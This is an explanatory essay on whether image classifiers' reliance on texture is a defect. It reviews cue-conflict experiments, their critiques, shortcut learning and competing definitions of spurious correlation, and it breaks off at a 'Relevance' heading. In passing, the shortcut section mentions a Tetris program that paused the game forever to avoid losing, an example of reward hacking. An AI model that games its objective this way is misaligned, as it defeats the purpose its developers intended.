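# When an image classifier should rely on texture, and when that reliance is a defect

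## The argument that relying on texture is a defect

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "teapot". It derives its rules from a large collection of labelled pictures, and those rules often depend on texture, or surface pattern, such as a zebra's stripes or a honeycomb's mesh of hexagons. Researchers have mostly treated this as a fault. People recognise a cat chiefly by its outline and its parts, so if a program labels a picture "elephant" when it shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the program seems to have learned the wrong thing.

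For some objects, though, a classifier should learn the texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) contrasts two examples. A waffled pattern is the main signal that separates a waffle from a pancake, so a classifier that has to tell them apart may need to learn it. But people call a garment an apron with or without a paisley print, so a classifier has no need to look for paisley. The paper mostly measures which textures classifiers associate with which objects, and both examples come from the strongest associations it found. Its closing discussion notes that no comprehensive study had yet worked out which situations call for learning texture.

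The waffle example needs a correction, because ImageNet has no waffle class. The classifiers in that paper learned from ImageNet, the standard collection for this kind of work, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The official class list, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, contains "apron" and "waffle iron" but neither "waffle" nor "pancake". Hoak and colleagues mention a "waffle object" in a footnote, but the class they linked to the waffled pattern in their measurements was "waffle iron". So an ImageNet classifier never has to separate waffles from pancakes. It also isn't obvious that the grid defines a waffle iron, since a closed one may show no grid.

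Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, suits the example better. Its description on Hugging Face lists both "pancakes" and "waffles" among its 101 labels, so a classifier trained on it has to choose between them, as in the example. The description gives 75,750 pictures for training and 25,250 for validation.

The slip does little harm to the original point, but it shows that the point depends on the *label set*, the classes among which the classifier must choose. The label set determines whether a texture matters. If the only choices are "waffle" and "bicycle", a waffle with its grid smoothed away should still be labeled "waffle", because nothing else on the list comes close. If "pancake" is also a choice, smoothing away the grid changes the correct label. A texture is *class-defining* if removing or changing it would change the correct label, given the label set. It is *incidental* if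 it goes with a class in the data but could change without changing the correct label. The grid is class-defining for waffles when "pancake" is on the list. Paisley is incidental to aprons on any list that is likely to be used.

### How a classifier comes to depend on a cue

A classifier learns from labelled pictures, which are called its *training data*. During training, the program computes an answer for each picture, compares it with the label people supplied, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the average error. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set, usually other pictures from the same source. The procedure does not specify which property of the picture should produce the answer. A *cue* is any property that a classifier can use to predict the label, such as an outline, a colour, a surface pattern, or the grass in the background.

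Most research on texture concerns one family of classifiers, convolutional neural networks. These networks consist of layers of simple computing units, each connected only to a small region of the layer before it (Boston University lecture slides, 2024). The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this design is used because nearby pixels are usually related. Units in the first layer respond to a few pixels, and units in later layers combine those responses over increasingly large areas.

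It is less clear what the upper layers respond to. The older account was that edges combine into parts such as wheels and windows, and the parts combine into a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with the texture hypothesis, that textures matter more to these networks than the overall shapes of objects. Several findings supported the texture hypothesis. Networks still recognised pictures after experimenters destroyed the overall layout but kept the texture. They did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. Networks that were restricted to small patches of the picture and could not compare distant parts still reached surprisingly high accuracy on ImageNet.

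Geirhos and colleagues attribute the reliance on texture to ImageNet rather than to the network's design, although a unit with a small field of view can pick up a texture but not an outline. They suggest that if textures are enough to get the labels right, a network need not learn much else.

### Texture, shape, reliance and preference

*Texture* is a repeated surface pattern that stays recognisable in a small patch of the image. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives honeycomb and dishrag as examples, because small pieces of these pictures, cut to various sizes, still show what they came from. Geirhos and colleagues use a more technical definition, an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means roughly that the mix of light, dark and colour has the same statistical make-up throughout the region. Under this definition a crowd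 of objects can count as a texture, such as many bottles side by side, though a single bottle does not.

*Shape* covers the outline of an object (global shape) and the geometry of its parts (local shape). The distinction matters because an iPod and a comic book have much the same rectangular outline, as Kim and colleagues point out, and only their parts distinguish them. Local shape is also close to texture, since a sheet of hexagonal cells is a texture even though each cell has a shape.

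Researchers don't all define texture the same way. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count fine surface detail and rapid local variation as texture along with repeated patterns, so their definition includes marks that never repeat, such as a scratch. Two research groups can therefore disagree about how much texture a network uses partly because they removed different things from the images.

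They can also disagree because they have measured different things. *Reliance* is how much a classifier's accuracy falls when a cue is removed. *Cue preference* is which cue the classifier follows when two cues indicate different classes, and *texture bias* is a preference for texture over shape in such a conflict. A classifier might follow the elephant skin whenever skin and outline conflict, yet lose little accuracy when texture is smoothed out of ordinary photographs, because the outline is enough to classify them. Burgert and colleagues explain that a cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous in the picture, even if it is not more predictive.

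### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a label that a model should not use, by some standard. That standard has to be stated, but often isn't. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes researchers for using all the terms in its title informally for the same basic problem, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies four different standards in use.

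A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model learns from a correlation in its data, and that succeeds on the training and standard test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the experimenters removed the link between position and class.

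At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on pictures of the same kind, so testing on more of them cannot distinguish the rules. The experimenters meant the network to use shape, but they concede that which rule counts as the intended one "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". Their examples of the same pattern well outside image recognition include a Tetris program that paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, a case of what researchers call reward hacking.

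### The three premises

Written out, the standard argument against texture runs as follows.

1. Image classifiers decide largely by texture.
2. Texture is not what makes an object a member of its class.
3. A rule built on a cue that does not make the class fails when cue and class come apart.

It follows that image classifiers have a defect that will not show in ordinary test scores but will show when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in the 2018 paper that networks trained on ImageNet may be taking a "shortcut" through texture, and linking texture reliance to shortcuts has since become routine. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, introduces shortcut learning as the name later work gave to such failures.

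The argument is still in use. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, call dependence on texture a "flaw" and propose a network that penalises it. They test the network on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and they treat the shape's class as the correct answer. In some of the pictures, the shape belongs to none of the network's ten classes, which include "cat" but not "dog". If the network answers "cat" for a picture with a dog's shape and a cat's fur, they count it as "fooled" by texture, even though none of its possible answers matches the shape. This scoring makes sense only if premise 2 is already settled.

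**Premise 1** comes from the experiments with conflicting cues. "Decide largely by texture" may describe what a classifier prefers when cues conflict or what it relies on in ordinary pictures. The argument depends on the second reading, because a cat's shape and fur appear together in ordinary pictures, so a preference that only artificial pictures bring out need not cause errors in use. Premise 1 would be false if classifiers kept most of their accuracy on pictures stripped of texture, and Burgert and colleagues maintain that networks trained on ImageNet do.

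**Premise 2** gets much less defence than the other two. Part of its support comes from human vision. Geirhos and colleagues cite developmental research from 1988 for the view that shape is the most important cue people use to recognise objects. Often the premise is taken for granted. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list texture with background and secondary objects as "non-essential features", and the published version of their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, keeps the list. The grouping is odd because a cow's hide is part of the cow, unlike the meadow it stands in.

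Geirhos and colleagues are more careful in their 2020 paper on shortcuts than much of the literature that cites it. They describe texture as "only one of many attributes that define an object", and say the mistake is to treat it as the whole definition. This claim is weaker than premise 2, because it counts against a classifier that ignores shape but not against one that uses texture together with shape. They also don't say how much texture is too much.

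Premise 2 is false for any class whose correct label would change if only its texture changed. Waffles may be one such class, at least when the list of classes includes pancakes. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes shape as "ill-defined or irrelevant" in whole fields of application, including microscope scans of tissue and samples of cloth. Since the premise can hold for aprons and fail for waffles, the argument has to be made class by class.

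**Premise 3** is the easiest to illustrate. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows well on grassland but fail when the cow is somewhere unusual, such as a beach. They also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

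A good score can hide the problem. In an invented example, a set of pictures shows 500 aprons, 450 of them paisley, and 500 lab coats, 25 of them paisley. The rule "paisley means apron, anything else means lab coat" gets 450 aprons and 475 lab coats right, an accuracy of 92.5%. In a shop where only 50 of the 500 aprons are paisley and the lab coats are as before, the same rule's accuracy falls to 52.5%, barely better than chance.

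Even before the move, the rule got every plain apron in the first collection wrong, but there were only 50 of them. Ye and colleagues explain that training minimises the average error over all pictures, so a model will come to rely on a cue that is easy to learn and usually right, and will do worse on the minority of pictures where cue and class disagree. For this reason researchers often report the average error alongside the error for the combination of class and cue on which the model does worst, which in the apron example is already 100% in the first collection.

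Premise 3 would be false if classifiers that use such a cue still gave correct answers when the cue no longer predicted the class, for instance because they had also learned other cues strong enough to outweigh it. Even if the premise is true, the damage depends on how often the cue fails to predict the class where the classifier is used. A shop that sells only paisley aprons and plain lab coats could use the paisley rule for years without an error.

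## Whether image classifiers rely on texture

The first premise, that image classifiers decide largely by texture, rests mainly on an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. Its result became the usual account of how networks differ from people. Critics have since found faults in the experiment's images and scoring, and other measures of texture use have produced quite different results.

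### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first showed people and networks pictures without texture. On black silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than the people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed because the pictures looked unlike photographs, not because the texture was missing. The researchers therefore made pictures that look more like photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

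They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and the textures for man-made objects were usually pictures of many objects of the same kind together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that a poor source picture could not explain a later error.

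They then merged the pictures in pairs by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. The program adjusts a new picture until it has the layout of the object photograph and the same mix of small visual features as the texture picture. The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the scoring because the shape and the texture came from the same category.

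Ten people each saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds at a time, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures, and the researchers mapped the networks' answers to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The score, called *shape bias*, is S / (S + T), where S is the number of pictures that the person or network assigned to the shape's category and T is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither category are not counted. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Another ten people, who were asked to ignore the shapes and go by texture, still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

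The score is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports its results with the same formula. But the formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there are many of these. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reported that their ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture's category for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose neither for the other 40%. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

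### Objections to the pictures

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to how the experiment was set up. The first is that style transfer carries over colour and bits of contour along with texture. A boat painted with "chair texture" therefore contains recognisable pieces of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those pieces. Kim and colleagues found statistical signs of the same leakage. For each class, they compared how well networks did on the merged pictures and on pictures that contain only shape. Success with the supposed texture was partly correlated with success on the shapes.

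Their second objection is that style transfer paints the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), Wolff and Wolff had already tested how much this matters by giving an ordinary ResNet-50 the original pictures with the background painted white. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 66%, and it chose the shape's category for about 44% of the pictures, up from 14%. The share of pictures it assigned to either the shape's or the texture's category stayed at about 66%, so the rise came from the network switching from texture to shape.

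When Wolff and Wolff also shrank the object to half its size, shape bias reached 88%. They had expected a rise, because halving an object's size quarters its textured area but only halves the length of its outlines. At that size, though, the network chose one of the two categories for only 57% of the pictures.

These tests used the same trained network, so a single classifier can appear biased towards texture or shape depending on how much of each cue the pictures contain. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that training networks on stylised pictures, a method meant to teach them shape, raised their scores on the original test about as much as masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks. A higher score may therefore mean only that a network responds less to texture in the background.

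Still, the textured backgrounds can't explain the whole gap between networks and people, because the people saw the same backgrounds and chose the shape anyway.

The third objection is that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards choosing by shape, especially when they were unsure. This is plausible but untested. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but they didn't show people pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, so we can't tell from their results whether the icons changed anyone's answers in 2018.

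A study by Kim and colleagues suggests another reason for the human score of 96%. They showed the old pictures to 22 people and asked for the categories of both the shape and the texture. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People may have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. If so, the 96% score is weaker evidence of which cue people prefer than it seems.

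### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers should stop testing classifiers on images with conflicting cues. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. This method measures reliance, which is needed to assess the first premise.

To disturb global shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts of the object, which disturbs local shape. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

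The test set had 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories. Most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, again for 200 milliseconds. They could click "not clear" if they recognised nothing. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

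| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training, the closest match to the networks of 2018, kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like a bias towards texture. People also lost the most accuracy from the finer shuffling, but far less than the network did.

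The same design with a modern training recipe kept 62% under the finer shuffling, so the weakness doesn't come from the design alone. But newer training doesn't always fix it, since MobileNetV3 also had a long modern training schedule and did worse than the basic ResNet-50.

The comparison between 80% and 28% is less fair than it looks, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues tested their tools on 800 ImageNet photographs, using numerical measures of fine detail and edge structure. The filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network with no texture at all to use would therefore probably have kept less than 80%. But the filter also removed a fifth of the measured shape, which must account for some of the lost accuracy.

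They acknowledge that cues overlap and that suppression "only reduces rather than eliminates features". Their texture measure is also based on variation within 11-pixel windows and on very fine detail, so it would barely register the damage if shuffling cut through a coarse pattern, such as the large squares of a quilt. Some of the accuracy they attribute to local shape could therefore come from coarse textures.

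Shuffling also leaves a grid of artificial edges. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling. Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole drop from shuffling. But the lines alone reduced this network's accuracy by almost half, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91% with the lines, so the basic ResNet-50 seems unusually sensitive to any odd-looking picture. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with silhouettes, because removing a cue also makes a picture unfamiliar.

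A smaller issue is that a network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, while people just picked a category. When the researchers accepted the network's top answer whatever its probability, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 84% without texture and 36% without local shape, so it still did much better without texture.

The label set matters more. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy under the texture filter and 24% under the finer shuffling. Local shape still mattered more than texture, since disturbing it did more harm for 88% of the classes. But the loss from smoothing texture was 38%, almost twice as large as with 16 broad categories. One likely reason is that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, and recognizing a dog isn't enough to tell them apart. The 800 photographs in the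 comparison with people were also unusually easy. Burgert and colleagues found that texture matters a good deal more in satellite images than in either of these tests.

### Measuring each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues accept much of this criticism but object to how the original score is calculated. A network that names the shape correctly in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that manages 80% and 20%, although the first can barely use either cue. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures, which makes it seem to have become better at recognizing shapes.

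They also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, the test records "cat". When all classes were allowed, the convolutional networks in their study identified the shape correctly in only 4% of the old pictures on average, and the texture in 21%.

Their replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture with separate pictures instead of conflicting ones. It covers 20 classes, with 300 source photographs each. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry and the cheetah. For a shape picture, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. In a test,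 66 people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so the pictures at least convey the intended features.

A picture's score depends on where the network ranks the correct class among all possible classes. The score is 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. The network's *shape sensitivity* is its average score on all the shape pictures, and its *texture sensitivity* is its average score on all the texture pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. It was about equally good with both cues, although the old test made it look heavily biased towards texture.

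Sensitivity in this sense measures how well the network performs when only one cue is available, not its preference for that cue or its reliance on it. A network that can recognise a honeycomb from a patch of hexagons might not rely on that texture, because it might recognise the honeycomb just as well with the hexagons blurred. Kim and colleagues also calculate a "preference" by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of both, but this number doesn't measure what the network does when cues conflict, because the benchmark never tests that case.

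Scoring shape and texture separately exposes errors in the old ratio. The clearest case is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures with tiny alterations designed to mislead it. On the new benchmark, one ResNet-50 trained against strong alterations had a shape sensitivity of 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's 0.56, and its texture sensitivity had also dropped, to 0.50. Yet its shape bias on the old test was about 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network, which would suggest that it had learned to see shapes.

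The reverse happened with eight networks whose training included blending pictures or masking parts of them. All eight were better than the ordinary network at using both cues, and much better at shape, but their scores on the old test, between 19% and 22%, did not reflect the improvement.

Researchers had also used the old test to study whether more accurate networks prefer shape or texture, and had reached opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues reproduced the contradiction. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in training, those that preferred texture on the old test were more accurate on ImageNet, but among networks of different designs with the same training, those that preferred shape were more accurate. When they measured preference with the new benchmark, networks that preferred shape were more accurate in both comparisons.

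The separate sensitivities are more informative. Among the ResNet-50s, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to both shape and texture, which counts against the idea that a good classifier should unlearn texture. But across convolutional designs, a more accurate network can be less sensitive to texture. BagNet-9, whose units each cover only a 9-by-9-pixel patch, had a texture sensitivity of 0.72, a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and an ImageNet accuracy of 46%. ResNet-152, whose units cover a far larger area, had a texture sensitivity of 0.52, a shape sensitivity of 0.64 and an accuracy of 78%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the size of this area drives both sensitivities, but note that a correlation can't prove it.

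They also object that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully deal with low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The objection about texture is fair, because the filter leaves much of it in place, but the one about ratios is weaker. Burgert and colleagues divide accuracy after suppression by accuracy before it, and they publish the original accuracies, which range from 86% to 97%, so readers can tell that the ratios don't come from nearly useless networks.

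Kim and colleagues also compared REFINED-BIAS with Burgert and colleagues' method on 31 specially trained ResNet-50s. They sorted the networks into five groups by training method and predicted which groups should rely more on shape than the ordinary network. The REFINED-BIAS results matched every prediction, but those from Burgert and colleagues' method did not. That method failed to detect the expected shift even in networks trained to use shape.

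A sceptic might give this little weight, because the predictions came partly from the researchers' own intuitions about what each kind of training does. The comparison also concerned preference, while Burgert and colleagues built their method to measure reliance. REFINED-BIAS matches the predictions only for carefully chosen classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts towards shape was statistically significant.

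### Preference and reliance can come apart

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a network adds up points for each class. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur gives "cat" three points and the outline gives it two, and no other class gets more than one. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by three points to two. If the fur is smoothed away instead, "cat" still wins with the two points from its outline.

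Real networks are less extreme but show the same split. When shape and texture conflict and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 picks one of them, it picks texture nearly four times out of five. Yet a ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy on everyday categories when a filter removes half the texture. These findings are compatible, so the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, overstates their case. They showed that reliance on texture is moderate, but they didn't repeat the conflict test with better pictures, so they can't rule out a preference for texture.

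Reliance also has more than one definition. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a classifier as relying on a cue if removing it lowers the score of the predicted class, whether or not the answer changes. By that definition the invented network relies on fur, because removing the fur lowers the score for "cat" from five points to two. Accuracy is the more useful measure for the argument against texture, since the supposed harm is wrong answers.

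On that measure, the first premise is too strong, because ordinary ImageNet networks don't classify ordinary photographs of everyday categories *largely* by texture. They do use texture, and when they have 1,000 classes to separate, removing only half of it lowers their accuracy by more than a third. A defender of the argument could adopt a weaker premise, that classifiers use texture enough to cause errors. That is probably true of many networks, but whether those errors count as a defect depends entirely on whether the texture belonged to the class.

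The premise is weaker still for models that learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned to match about 400 million pictures with their captions. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, it came closer to people than any other network and kept 95% of its accuracy without texture. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, and three of DINOv2, a large model trained on pictures without captions. All six leaned towards shape on the new benchmark, though the old test showed no clear preference for shape across the OpenCLIP models. These results come from using the part of each model that processes pictures as a classifier, so they don't show how a chatbot built on a similar component answers questions about a photograph.

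### Why training favours some cues

Convolutional networks can learn shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this with large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. They trained some networks to name the large letter, which stands in for shape, and others to name the small one, which stands in for texture. Both network designs they tested learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. So if networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture, something about that training must cause the preference.

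Random cropping is one cause of texture reliance. During training, developers usually show the network a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A small crop from a picture of a dog often contains fur but no outline, so texture predicts the label in almost every crop, while global shape does so only in some. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, which gives developers a reason to keep cropping at random. Distorting colours and adding blur and noise to the training pictures also raised shape bias, to 36% even with random crops.

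The labels may also cause texture bias. A network that has to separate dog breeds with similar bodies has to learn their coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on tasks that don't use the labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and then fitting only the final layers to the classes. Some of these tasks reduced texture bias and others increased it, but every network still classified by texture most of the time. So the need to separate similar classes can't be the whole explanation, although fitting the final layers still used the labels.

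Wolff and Wolff offer a more general account, in which a cue's size matters more than its kind. They trained networks to recognise particular pairs of items in simple pictures, with the items chosen from three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Then they tested the networks on mixed pairs, where each item pointed to a different class. The networks tended to choose the class of the item that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes reversed the preferences, and among items of similar size the researchers found no general preference for texture, shape or colour.

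An item was less attractive if its appearance varied between pictures, if it resembled an item of another class, or if it was missing from some pictures of its own class. Wolff and Wolff sum this up as signal minus noise. The formula has no units and comes from toy pictures, so it can't predict what a network will do with a particular photograph. But it does suggest why networks often rely on texture in photographs. Fur covers most of a cat and looks much the same in every pose, while the cat's outline changes whenever it moves.

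How much a classifier relies on texture also depends on how reliably texture predicts the class during training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* describes an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, each overlaid with one of ten artificial textures. The researchers varied how often the texture matched the object's class. When it matched 10% of the time, which is no better than chance, the trained networks followed the texture in 7% of pictures where texture and object conflicted. When it matched 75% of the time, they followed the texture in 75% of such pictures and named the object correctly in 9%.

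The researchers then continued training all the networks on pictures in which texture predicted the class well. The networks that had started with uninformative textures followed the texture in 83% of conflicts after one pass through the new data, and in all of them after 48 passes. Their early training did almost nothing lasting to prevent them from relying on texture once it predicted the training labels well.

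## Four standards for calling a cue spurious

A network that relies on a texture because the texture predicted its training labels has learned a real regularity. Calling that regularity spurious requires a standard. Statisticians have long called a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both correlated variables.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, by Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang, uses the moon as an example. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. The correlation is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, but it is also stable, so someone who used the brightness of the night to predict the tides might do fairly well.

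A popular test of causation is to change one variable and see whether another changes. Under a causal standard, then, a cue is legitimate if changing it changes the correct label, and spurious if it doesn't. Filling in a waffle's grid changes the correct label from "waffle" to "pancake", if the classifier has both labels, so the grid is a legitimate cue. Printing paisley on a lab coat doesn't make it an apron, and leading a camel onto a pasture doesn't make it a cow, so the paisley and the pasture are spurious cues.

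This reading is narrower than the statistical one. It concerns whether changing the cue would change the label, not the reverse. The correlation between cows and pasture is arguably causal in the reverse direction, since cows stand on grass partly because they are cows and farmers put them there.

### How researchers use the word

Machine-learning researchers rarely apply a causal standard of either kind. Bell and Wang explain that training data are a fixed snapshot of the world, so researchers cannot change a cue and observe the effect, and inferring causes from the snapshot alone is very hard.

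To find out what researchers use instead, they searched an academic database for papers that mention "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut". They kept papers that had at least one citation and were free to read, which left 713. They discarded irrelevant and low-quality papers from a random sample of 200, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies, for a total of 65. The two of them read all 65, compared their interpretations and agreed on four recurring reasons for calling a correlation spurious. They then applied these categories to the rest of the 713, which added 222 relevant papers, for a total of 287.

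The most common reason was *generalisability*, the idea that models should use only correlations that also hold on unseen data. It appeared in 126 papers (44%). *Relevance* to the task appeared in 104 (36%), and *harmfulness*, meaning social or ethical harm, in 80 (28%). *Human-likeness*, the idea that a model should use the correlations a person would use, appeared in 53 (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. A paper could count under more than one heading.

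These counts are approximate, because many papers never define the word and the coders had to infer a standard from each paper's stated reasons for tackling the problem. The coders looked for reasons that didn't fit the four categories and found none, but almost any reason can fit a category as broad as "relevance".

The pneumonia system's use of a metal token on the scan to recognise hospitals is a defect by all four standards. The token has nothing to do with the disease, the rule failed at new hospitals, no doctor would diagnose that way, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient. It makes no difference here which standard a researcher has in mind, but it often does when the cue is texture.

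### Generalisability

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) base their account of shortcuts on generalisability. They narrow down the possible decision rules in stages, using the example of telling stars from moons. They start with every rule, even useless ones. A white pixel is an *uninformative* feature. Moons have white pixels too, so answering "star" whenever a picture contains one fails even on the training pictures.

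Many rules classify the training pictures correctly, but some of these fail on new pictures of the same kind because they use *overfitting* features, which are chance details of the particular training pictures. Of the rules that also succeed on new pictures of the same kind, some are shortcuts, such as classifying by position. The *intended solution*, classifying by shape, keeps working when the objects change position or size. Researchers distinguish shortcuts from the intended solution with an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures.

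The main advantage of this standard is that developers can measure it by collecting pictures taken under other conditions and counting the classifier's errors. They don't need a theory of what makes something a star.

But they have to decide which conditions to include. Bell and Wang point out that any correlation fails in some possible data, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious. Even a classifier that relies on shape may fail if it expects round or square waffles and a café bakes them as hearts. Papers often require success in "real-world scenarios" or under "natural distribution shifts", but these phrases don't specify whether pictures from another city are enough or should come from another continent.

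It also isn't enough to ask whether a network generalises at all, because it can generalise in ways nobody wanted. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that extend what they learned to new pictures by labelling certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty.

A defender of the standard can reply that developers should name the conditions in advance. One proposal that Bell and Wang cite is to let several parties with different interests, including the people who will use the model, define the tests. Another is to require that a correlation hold under every change that doesn't affect the correct label. But developers would need to know which changes those are, and it is disputed whether changing the waffle's grid is one of them.

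The same difficulty affects Geirhos and colleagues' advice on designing tests. They propose that a good test uses data that clearly differ from the training data, has a well-defined intended solution, and is hard for most current models. Their example of a test without a solution is white noise, for which no label would be right.

Suppose testers smooth the grid out of pictures of waffles, and a classifier calls them pancakes. The testers have found a shortcut if they kept the label "waffle", but the classifier has passed if they changed the label to "pancake". The test can't show whether the grid defines a waffle, because the testers had to decide that before they could label the pictures.

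It makes sense to prefer hard tests when time is limited, because a test that every model passes reveals little. But if current models use texture and researchers keep only the tests these models fail, they will tend to collect tests that disrupt texture. Those tests can show that a texture rule sometimes fails, but not how often it will fail in use.

In the three examples, whether the cue counts as spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. The waffle's grid should work as a cue in most kitchens, unless whipped cream covers it. Paisley predicts aprons in some shops but not in others. The pasture rule works as long as the cows are on grass and the other animals are not.

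### Relevance

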